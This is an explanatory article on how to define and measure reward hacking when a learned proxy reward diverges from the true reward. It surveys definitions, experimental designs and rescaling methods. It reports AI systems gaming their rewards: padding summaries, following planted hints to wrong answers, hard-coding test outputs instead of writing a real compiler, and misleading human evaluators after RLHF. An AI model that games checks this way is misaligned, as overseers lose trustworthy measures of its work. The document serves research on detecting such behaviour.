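# Measuring reward hacking when a learned proxy reward diverges from the true reward

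## Proxy reward, true reward and what counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which an agent raises the score it is trained on without getting better at what its designers wanted, or while getting worse at it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a formal study of the subject, opens with the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The boat's failure is easy to see, but most cases are less obvious. Detecting them means comparing the proxy reward, on which the agent trains, with the true reward, which represents what the designers want.

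Reinforcement learning works by trial and scoring. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions which brought more reward become more likely. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, written π. Today that rule is usually a neural network, and it usually gives every possible action a probability rather than picking one outright. The return of a single run is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

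return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Two runs of the same policy can earn different returns by chance, so researchers rate a policy by its average return over many runs, J(π). The setup is usually simpler for language models. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the return is the single reward given at the end.

### Why designers train a reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted a language model to write summaries that faithfully convey a Reddit post to someone who reads only the summary. No program computes how well a summary does this. People can judge it, but slowly. The project's 64,832 human comparisons took labellers thousands of hours. A training run requires many more judgements, and requires them immediately. In a later summarisation experiment, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy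 Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, scored 300,000 sampled summaries in one ordinary run.

The way round this is to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what the labellers would have said. A labeller sees a post x and two summaries and picks the better one. The reward model reads the post and one summary y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

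P(y₁ beats y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two summaries have equal scores, the labeller has a 50% chance of picking either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring summary's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), which makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The training data contain no target scores, so the network is fitted to produce the scores that best reproduce those choices. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Reinforcement learning then used the score as its reward, minus a penalty for drifting far from the starting policy.

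The learned reward matched human preferences well but somewhat favoured longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two main reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Given a reward model, every policy π has two average rewards, both calculated over the same outputs from π. J_proxy(π) is the average proxy reward, and J_true(π) is the average true reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cautions that the true reward is an idealisation, replaced in practice by another imperfect instrument such as expert review or independently written tests, and that a study should state what that instrument measures.

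### Four outcomes of training

A small invented example makes the possibilities concrete. Let the true reward of a summary be a careful reader's mark out of ten. Let the reward model give exactly that mark to a 40-word summary, but add a point for every 20 words above 40 and take off a point for every 20 words below:

R_proxy = R_true + (words − 40)/20

Here are five policies that a summariser might have, the one it starts with and four that it might end up with.

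| Policy | Its summaries | Average words | J_true | J_proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Plain, miss some points | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Fuller | Add the missing points | 60 | 6 | 7 |
| Padded | Repeat themselves and guess at details | 120 | 4 | 8 |
| Garbled | Half incoherent | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Terse | Keep only what matters | 20 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

If training moves the summariser from the starting policy to the fuller one, both averages rise. Designers hope for this result and often get it. In experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers preferred the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation.

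If the summariser starts producing garbled text, the average proxy reward and the average true reward both fall. Training has failed, perhaps because the step size is too large. This is not reward hacking, because the agent has not raised the proxy reward it was trained to maximise.

Moving to the padded policy raises the proxy reward from 5 to 8 and lowers the true reward from 5 to 4. Researchers agree that this is reward hacking. A single run can also pass through several of these outcomes, with the average proxy and true rewards both rising for a while before the true reward falls.

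Training on the proxy seldom produces the last possibility, a lower proxy reward with a higher true reward, because training pushes the proxy reward up. It occurs when someone repairs a hack. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used one language model to repeatedly rewrite another's instructions to raise its reward. In one setting, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The proxy reward was given for the hinted answer whenever there was a hint, while the true reward was always given for the correct answer. The rewritten instructions described the exploits openly, so the researchers could use another model to delete those passages. Across the settings they tested, the deletion lowered the proxy reward and raised the true reward, so a team tracking only the proxy would have recorded the repair as a regression.

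This scheme does not cover ties, which matter in practice. Wahi reports that a change to a production system's prompt raised the pass rate on one of a judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Whether this change counts as reward hacking depends on the definition used.

### Three definitions and where they disagree

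Skalse and colleagues define hackability, a property of a pair of rewards. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The reward model in the example is hackable because the padded policy scores higher than the starting policy on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward. It is hackable even if training stops at the fuller policy and no summariser ever pads anything.

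Hackability is very hard to avoid. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. The true reward is one point for each of three rooms cleaned, and the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If each policy is a fixed list of rooms, the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is unhackable. This changes if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning just the attic scores 1 under both rewards, while cleaning the whole house on four days out of ten, and nothing on the others, scores 0.8 under the proxy and 1.2 under the true reward. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the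 same value. This is because average return is a sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. When neither exception holds, there is always a small shift in behaviour that raises one sum and lowers the other.

Nearly every real proxy is hackable, so knowing that a proxy is hackable tells us little about a particular training run. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also point out that the definition is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the policy that training produces does well or badly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement for an unhackable proxy too restrictive.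 They also raise a problem with equating hacking with a fall in true reward. Optimising the exact negative of the true reward makes the true reward fall, but it seems odd to call this hacking because the negative was never a reasonable proxy.

The update-level definition looks at what training did. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, say that an update from π to π′ induces reward hacking if

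J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

They describe this as complementary to hackability, which seems right, because hackability means that a bad move exists somewhere, while the update-level definition tests whether a particular move was bad. The step from starting to padded meets the update-level definition, but the step to fuller does not. Wahi applies the same test between successive steps of optimisation but warns that it can miss exploits that are present from the beginning or that leave quality unchanged, as the change of vocabulary did.

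Many researchers therefore use the term more loosely, for any case in which the proxy rises more than the true reward, so that the proxy gap (J_proxy minus J_true, on a common scale) grows. Some papers, including *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), subtract in the other direction, so the sign needs checking before comparing figures. The best argument for the looser usage comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which training on human feedback raised human approval of a model's answers by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely rose. Under the update-level definition, this is not reward hacking, because correctness did not fall. But that definition misses something people care about, since the people checking the programs misjudged 45.7% of them after training,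 up from 31.3%.

The looser usage has a different weakness in that it depends on units. Suppose a reward model made no ranking errors but doubled every mark. A genuine improvement from 5 to 6 would then raise the proxy by 2 and the true reward by 1. The fuller policy produced the same figures, but its extra point came from length. Hackability and the update-level definition don't have this problem, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the order of the averages.

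The table applies the two definitions that concern a change of policy. It has no column for hackability because this pair of rewards is hackable, so the entry would be "yes" in every row.

| Change of policy | Change in J_proxy | Change in J_true | Update-level definition | Looser usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to fuller | +2 | +1 | No | Hacking |
| Starting to padded | +3 | −1 | Hacking | Hacking |
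| Starting to garbled | −2 | −2 | No | No |
| Starting to terse | −0.5 | +0.5 | No | No |
| Garbled to padded | +5 | +1 | No | Hacking |
| Terse to starting | +0.5 | −0.5 | Hacking | Hacking |

### Why a measurement needs a second policy

The last two rows use the same five policies and scores but change the policy used for comparison. Compared with the starting policy, the padded summariser is a clear case of hacking under the update-level definition. Compared with the garbled one, it is an improvement on both proxy and true reward. If the summariser was terse before, the starting policy itself becomes the product of hacking. These verdicts are all correct because each rests on a different comparison, so a report that says "the policy hacked its reward" is incomplete unless it names the other policy.

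Definitions of reward hacking that examine only the trained policy can flag a harmless proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes roughly this approach and defines hacking as occurring wherever the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward for some state and action. A proxy equal to the true reward plus a large constant, a case Wahi discusses, meets this definition everywhere. It still ranks every output correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Such offsets are a realistic concern because a reward model's zero is arbitrary. Comparing two policies removes the problem because the constant cancels.

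Another approach labels individual outputs. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts a programming answer as a hack if it scores above one threshold on the test harness used in training and below another on a better, hidden test suite. This is useful for finding bad outputs, but it does not by itself show that training caused them, because the starting policy will have produced some by accident. The important measure is how much the rate of hacks has risen from the starting policy's rate.

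Hackability also compares two policies, but it considers every pair in a set, so the result depends on which set is chosen. In the robot example, the same proxy is unhackable if the policies are fixed lists of rooms, but hackable if the robot may also act at random. The other definitions require one particular policy. Opryshko and colleagues use the policy just before the update, while Laidlaw and colleagues use a base policy on whose behaviour the proxy and the true reward correlate. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one of these choices over another.

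### What is special about learned proxies

Besides reward models, proxies include formulas that designers write by hand, such as points for power-ups in the boat race. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) deliberately builds a divergence between proxy and true reward into a toy environment, so that the size of the divergence is known exactly. Other proxies are programs that check an answer, which are less trustworthy than they sound. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, note that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete. Still, a person can read a formula or a test suite and look for loopholes.

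A learned proxy offers nothing comparable to read, so its errors are unknown until someone tests for them. For example, some reward models overrate length, as the one in the summariser example does, while others penalise it. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward gains from human-feedback training came largely from longer responses, and that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). All five made length-related errors. An older model favoured verbosity, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove that bias, penalised it, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above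 a verbose correct one.

Learned proxies also tend to get worse as training proceeds, even though the reward model itself does not change. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives the identity behind this:

J_proxy(π) − J_true(π) = average of (R_proxy − R_true) over the outputs of π

The average is over the current policy's outputs, but the reward model learned from other outputs, typically those of the starting policy, and training kept its errors small only on those. As the policy moves towards outputs that were rare in that data, the bound on the error loosens. Ackermann and colleagues show that more data of the same kind does not fix this. If the network cannot represent human preferences perfectly, unlimited comparisons from the starting policy give the best fit for that policy but generally a worse one for later policies.

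They tested this by retraining the reward model during the run on the same human-style labels, reweighted toward examples that resemble the current policy's outputs. A gold reward model, a stronger model standing in for human judges, scored the resulting summaries above the references 73.6% of the time, against 62.9% for standard training. Part of the gain comes from also relaxing the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. In a separate comparison with a single run of each variant, relaxing the penalty alone raised this rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

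The proxy's error tends to grow during training, but not always. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a learned judge scored a small language model's answers through 100 training steps while the experimenters logged whether each of the 25,600 samples was actually correct. The judge's average score stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true average throughout, on answers it had not seen during calibration.

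An error in the proxy also does no damage unless training moves the policy towards the outputs it affects. Shang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients, wrong scores on outputs the starting policy almost never produces have a negligible effect over a fixed stretch of training. Some errors even help, because a policy can stall for a very long time on a mediocre output that is more likely at the start than the best one, and a proxy that underrates the mediocre output steers the policy past it. A complete list of a reward model's mistakes would therefore not be enough to predict how much hacking to expect, since the same mistake can be harmful, harmless or useful depending on where the policy starts and how it learns.

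## Setting up an experiment in which the true reward is known

To measure how much reward hacking a proxy causes, researchers have to train a policy on the proxy and score the policy's outputs with both the proxy and the true reward. They must be able to compute the true reward for any output, and the agent must never receive it. Such a reward rarely exists outside experiments, because anyone who had one would train on it directly. Researchers therefore build tasks in which the true reward is known.

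Researchers have five main ways to set up an experiment with a known true reward. These range from having the designer write the reward, which makes it correct by definition, to using the consensus of several language models. The designs with the most trustworthy true reward also tend to resemble real training the least, so researchers still use the others.

### A simulated task with a hidden score

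In a simulation, the designer writes both rewards as code, gives the agent one (the observed reward) and logs the other (the hidden score). The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, work this way. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grids into text so language models could play them. In one puzzle, the shortest route crosses a hazardous area, and the observed reward penalizes this less than the hidden score does. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. When the researchers trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap widened. These models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled into it before discovering the safe one.

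Simulations take few resources to run, and both the observed reward and the hidden score are exact for every step of every run. However, the hidden score measures only the behavior it was designed to count. In a puzzle about shutdown, the hidden score is high when the agent does not resist interruption, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 41.3, about the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an item to collect. In a boat race on a grid, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect reward instead of completing laps, yet its hidden score (12.7) was higher than its observed reward (9.4). The exploit is clear from the record of its moves, but subtracting one score from the other would not have revealed it.

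A low hidden score could also mean that the model did not know the goal. Çağatan and Zhao left the goal out of their prompts so that models would not recognise a safety test and behave accordingly. To check whether this explained the low scores, they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, and its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without that instruction. They conclude that the prompt is not the main problem, but the instruction alone closed more than half of the gap between the two models' scores.

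### Known answers and a planted flaw

A task with an answer key gives a true reward almost as solid as a simulation's, and it can use ordinary language. The designer then adds a flaw to the proxy on purpose. The hinted questions that Biddulph and Carroll used, where the proxy rewards the wrong option that a hint points to, are a clean example. They come from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and the hints, which appear on half of them, take six forms:

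- a user who says they believe in the option
- an earlier message in which the assistant already chose it
- a black square beside it
- a block of metadata with an answer field
- a fake Python function that checks for it
- a message claiming unauthorised access to the answer

A program can detect hacks by comparing the chosen letter with the hinted one, so nobody has to judge the responses. It is also easy to calculate how the exploit changes both rewards. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers. If it ignores the hints, its true reward is 0.80 and its proxy reward is a little over 0.40, since it earns almost nothing on the hinted half. If it follows every hint, its proxy reward is 0.90 and its true reward is 0.40. Several instructions that Biddulph and Carroll's optimiser wrote produced nearly these last two numbers. With one of them, the model followed 98% of the hints and scored 0.90 on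 the proxy and 0.38 on the true reward.

An optimiser can easily find an exploit that more than doubles the proxy reward, but few real graders reward an exploit this much. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) goes further and lets a model edit the program that grades its code. The paper acknowledges that this is meant to make hacking observable, and that production systems are not usually set up this way because restricting the model's permissions would be simpler. Such experiments are useful for studying what a hack looks like once it exists, but they provide little evidence about how often hacking happens elsewhere.

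The true reward also can't be measured exactly when a task has no answer key. In their two other settings, which concern flattery and self-criticism, Biddulph and Carroll used language models to judge which responses were hacks. These judgments matched those of human annotators in 48 of 60 comparisons.

### Held-out tests beside visible ones

Large programs have no answer key, but they do have tests, and a designer can show the agent some tests and keep others back. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this for 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The coding agent receives a written specification and a visible test suite, in which each test covers one feature. The held-out suite combines the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping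 rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test can require all three in one query. The agent revises its program again and again to pass more visible tests. No weights change, so the thing under optimisation is the program rather than a policy. The researchers then calculate

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

For every task they also supply a reference program that passes both suites, which shows that the held-out tests are passable.

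The clearest exploit came from an agent that had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table and returned them. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because its visible score was lower.

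Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but did not share information. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues count such cases towards reward hacking, though they note that these were not deliberate.

I would be more hesitant to count tests that combine features, because they are harder even for an honest programmer. If each feature works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs three of them passes only 73% of the time (0.9³), which is 17 points lower than a test of one feature, even without gaming.

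Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible suite, which should shrink the gap if agents had merely lacked a reason to make the features work together. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, but it grew by 25 points in the compiler task and barely changed in several others, so part of the gap seems to reflect difficulty.

A small gap is not conclusive either, because the held-out suite is incomplete too. The design also requires two test suites and a working reference program for each task, and model use in the experiments cost $38,904.

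### A gold reward model that stands in for people

Summaries, advice and most other writing have neither an answer key nor a test suite. Human judgement is the natural true reward, but it is too costly for tracking small changes throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the human labellers. Its score is the true reward by stipulation, and it can score any output at once. They proceeded as follows:

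1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 language models on human-written demonstrations of how to follow instructions. This gave them the starting policies, most of which had 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).
2. As the gold reward model they took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences.
3. They had the policy write two responses to the same prompt, scored both with the gold model and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons in this way.
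4. They held out 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
5. They optimised a policy against one proxy at a time. Some runs used reinforcement learning. Others used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite.
6. They scored the resulting outputs with the gold model, which played no part in the optimisation, and compared the two scores after rescaling them.

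As optimisation went on, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

This design is useful because the proxy's errors arise as they do in a real reward model, from a limited network learning from a limited number of comparisons, so the designer doesn't have to add them deliberately. The designer can also vary one factor at a time, such as the size of the proxy or the amount of data. However, with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data did not. A policy trained on a proxy that is close to chance would be optimizing noise, which is a different problem from reward hacking.

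However, the gold model is itself a learned proxy for what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Human labellers sometimes choose behaviour that only looks good, as in an earlier experiment where a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such choices learns the same mistake, and the experiment cannot detect it.

They also warn that reward models' errors may be correlated. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, padding raises both scores and looks like a real improvement, so the experiment underestimates hacking. The labels are also more consistent than people's would be, since the gold model always prefers the response it scores higher. Gao and colleagues added randomness to the labels and got noisier results.

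### A panel of stronger judges

The last option keeps the real training setup and uses better judges afterwards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) applies it to medical and scientific questions. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. During training, one language model, the verifier, judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For evaluation only, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marks the same responses against the same rubric, and the researchers combine the marks with the same weights. The two rewards differ only in which models did the marking, so a gap between them isolates verifier error.

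They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak verifier and with a strong one. Before training, they measured how often each candidate verifier agreed with the panel's majority on individual criteria. GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, agreed on 82.9% of medical and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong one, agreed on 92.1% in both fields. The weak verifier erred mostly by giving undeserved credit, which a policy can learn to exploit.

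With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and levelled off. To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 training iterations earlier, and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

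These percentages don't by themselves show that the policy deteriorated, because a verifier that errs at random also gives new wrong credits at every checkpoint, and the share of wrong credits grows if real improvements run out. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provides better evidence of deterioration. On it, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept its gains.

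Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel members, and the verifiers that the panel checks, with human experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field, using a score out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, modestly below the panel. The strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1, level with the panel, so the human comparison gives no reason to side with the panel when those two disagree.

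Using the same rubric on both sides is the design's main strength, but it also prevents the design from detecting faults in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues showed this by having the panel models compare the trained medical model with the original, first with the rubric and then without it. Even when the model had been trained with the strong verifier, judges with the rubric preferred it on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and little went to things it should avoid.

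Each main training run used 16 high-end GPUs for about a day and a half, and three frontier models had to grade every response at every checkpoint. These demands limited the researchers to one run per configuration.

### Checking that the two rewards come apart

With any design, researchers can run some quick checks before training to see whether the experiment could produce an informative result. The simplest is to write an honest policy and a cheating policy by hand and score both.

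*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* sets up such an experiment with a robot in a 5 × 5 grid that has four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of the cells that do not look dirty, and the true reward is the number of deliveries to the bin. An untouched grid scores 20 on the proxy, out of a maximum of 24. The table gives averages over 20 random layouts.

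| Hand-coded policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Covers any dirt it stands on | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Carries dirt to the bin | 23.9 | 3.6 |

The honest policy earns a high true reward, so a trained agent's score of zero would not mean that the task is impossible. The cheating policy earns a high proxy reward without any real cleaning. An agent trained on the proxy then behaved like the cheating policy. It reached a proxy reward of 23, covered two dirty cells and delivered nothing. That training run used a single layout, so it is narrower evidence than the earlier check.

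The exploit earned only 0.1 more than the intended behavior, yet the agent still learned it. Covering dirt takes one action, while a delivery takes a long sequence of moves that an agent exploring at random seldom completes. How easy an exploit is to discover can therefore matter as much as how much reward it earns.

### Checking that the proxy is credible and the exploit pays

A proxy can diverge from the true reward simply because it is absurd, and we learn little from such a proxy about the ones people would actually use. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small experiment from 2026, includes an explicit test for this problem. In Wordle, a player has six guesses at a secret word. After each guess, a green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks one in the wrong place. The player was a language model with half a billion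 parameters that had first learned the game by imitating a rule-based player. The true reward was higher the sooner the model solved the word, whereas the proxies rewarded coloured tiles.

Each proxy had to pass a first gate before the experimenter trained on it. A competent policy, trained mainly to solve the game, and a random policy each played the same 150 secret words. The lift, which is the competent policy's proxy reward divided by the random policy's, had to be at least 1.5, and the proxy's correlation with the true reward had to be at least 0.30. The experimenter included one proxy that rewarded only yellow tiles to confirm that the gate could reject a proxy.

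| Proxy | Lift | Correlation with true reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green worth twice as much as yellow | 2.41 | 0.75 | Pass |
| Green and yellow worth the same | 1.91 | 0.72 | Pass |
| Yellow worth more than green | 1.72 | 0.67 | Pass |
| Only yellow counts | 0.79 | −0.16 | Fail |

For a second check after training, the trained policy and its starting policy played the same 200 secret words. The trained policy counted as a hacker only if it earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the starting policy, which is the update-level definition applied to the whole training run.

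The experimenter made seven attempts with reinforcement learning, each meant to make hacking easier than the last, but no policy passed. The table shows the share of words that the policy solved, with the starting policy's share in brackets. The starting share varies because the experimenter changed the evaluation procedure between attempts.

| Attempt | Proxy | Reward for a game | Penalty for drifting | Words solved |
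|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green worth double | Average over turns | 0.05 | Not reported |
| 2 | Green worth double | Average over turns | 0.01 | Not reported |
| 3 | Equal | Average over turns | 0.01 | 66.5% (57.5%) |
| 4 | Yellow worth more | Average over turns | 0.01 | 68.0% (57.5%) |
| 5 | Green worth double | Sum over turns | 0.01 | 63.5% (57.5%) |
| 6 | Yellow worth more | Sum over turns | 0.01 | 58.0% (60.5%) |
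| 7 | Yellow worth more | Sum over turns | None | 60.5% (60.5%) |

In attempts 3 to 5 the flawed proxies produced better Wordle players. To find out why, the experimenter calculated how much proxy reward cheating could add. For each secret word, a program that knew the answer looked for the guesses with the highest proxy reward, whether or not they helped to solve the word, and compared the result with ordinary good play. When the reward was an average over turns, cheating added only about 0.03 with the first proxy and, realistically, 0.04 with the yellow-heavy one. Ordinary good play earned about 0.46 on the yellow-heavy proxy, so cheating increased the reward by less than a tenth. A policy could gain more by getting better at the game. This calculation needs no training and would have been more useful before the first attempt.

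Adding up the reward over turns made cheating much more rewarding, because a player who delays the solution keeps collecting tiles. With the yellow-heavy proxy, such a player could earn 3.2 to 3.4, against 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solver. In attempt 6, the policy began to delay the solution, and its games lengthened to six turns on average, but by the end of training they were back to 3.75. Attempt 7 removed the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, but the policy still did not learn to hack the reward.

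Summing the proxy instead of averaging it made hacking more rewarding but the proxy less credible. The first gate had approved the yellow-heavy proxy as an average. As a sum over the same games, it had a correlation of −0.06 with solving the word. In general, the more closely a proxy follows the true reward, the less there is to gain by departing from the true reward. The second gate also measured the average, even for attempts 6 and 7, which had trained on the sum. In attempt 7 the true reward fell from 0.297 to 0.278, and the published results do not show whether the summed proxy rose at the same time. The "no hacker" result is therefore better supported for the earlier attempts than for the last one.

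### Making a hacker by imitation

Training did not produce models that hacked the reward, so the experimenter trained a language model to copy a scripted teacher that did. The teacher chose the guesses with the highest expected yellow-heavy reward and avoided words that might end the game. The first student narrowly failed the second gate because it had learned to avoid solutions but not to collect tiles. After that, the experimenter scored each teacher before training a student on it. The next student passed easily, with a proxy reward of 0.521, but solved only 12.5% of its words.

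A later student learned from a teacher that collected tiles for the first few turns and then tried to win. This student solved more words than the starting policy (64.5% against 53.0%), and its proxy reward rose from 0.390 to 0.527. But it took longer to solve them, and its true reward fell from 0.245 to 0.207. An experimenter who defined the true reward as the share of words solved would have recorded this policy as an improvement.

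Policies like these are useful for testing a detector, because the experimenter knows which ones are hackers. But they learn the exploit by imitation rather than discovering it themselves, so they cannot show how likely hacking is, when it begins or how it develops. The damage they do also depends largely on how the experimenter wrote the teacher. All of the testbed's certified hackers exploited the same proxy and learned from versions of the same teacher. Later attempts to recognise them from logged games may therefore have relied on that teacher's unusual choice of words, which a hacker that emerged from reinforcement learning might not share.

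## Calculating how much of a proxy gain is spurious

When rewards are learned, the difference between a policy's average proxy reward and its average gold reward is meaningful only after both are put on a common scale. A reward model's zero is arbitrary, and the size of its unit depends on details of its training. If a summary scores 5.0 under the proxy and 0.5 under the gold model, the proxy has not necessarily overrated it.

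### Putting both rewards on one scale

Gao and colleagues, who used a gold reward model in place of human labellers, made their scores comparable in three steps after the training runs had finished:

1. They centred every reward model on the starting policy, subtracting a constant so that this policy's average score was 0.
2. They divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. A gold gain of 1 then means a rise of one standard deviation.
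3. They multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant so that the proxy's confidence matched the gold model's.

The last step rescales the proxy's scores, because the training labels recorded which response the gold model preferred but not by how much. Gao and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each difference in gold scores into a probability, called a soft label. For example, a gold lead of 0.1 becomes a 52% chance of being preferred rather than a certain win. They then chose the multiplier for the proxy's scores that brought its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the soft labels.

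Some invented numbers show how much the steps matter. The two policies and all their outputs stay the same from row to row.

| Stage | Proxy average, starting → trained | Gold average, starting → trained | Trained policy's proxy minus gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.0 → 5.0 | −1.0 → 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Both centred | 0 → 3.0 | 0 → 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gold divided by its standard deviation (1.5) | 0 → 3.0 | 0 → 1.0 | 2.0 |
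| Proxy multiplied by 0.5 | 0 → 1.5 | 0 → 1.0 | 0.5 |

Reporting the spurious gain as a percentage is no more reliable than reporting it as a difference. In the last row, a third of the proxy gain has no matching gold gain, but without the final multiplication the share would be two-thirds.

None of the steps changes which of two responses a model scores higher, so best-of-n sampling would have picked the same responses on either scale. Gao and colleagues think the reinforcement learning runs would also have changed little, because their optimiser, Adam, is insensitive to the overall size of the loss.

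The resulting scale is still partly a matter of choice. The gold standard deviation depends on the outputs in the sample, so a more varied set of outputs makes the same improvement look smaller. The multiplier is fitted to a particular set of validation comparisons and may not suit the outputs the policy produces late in training. Centring on the starting policy is also a substantive choice, because it makes that policy the reference point.

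Biddulph and Carroll avoided this problem by having the same model, GPT-5-mini, judge both the proxy and the part of the true reward they wanted to compare directly with it. They used the stronger GPT-5 for the other parts. A lenient judge then inflates both averages alike. But mistakes the judge makes on both sides also cancel, so the comparison cannot reveal them.

### The gap, the adjusted gap and the spurious share

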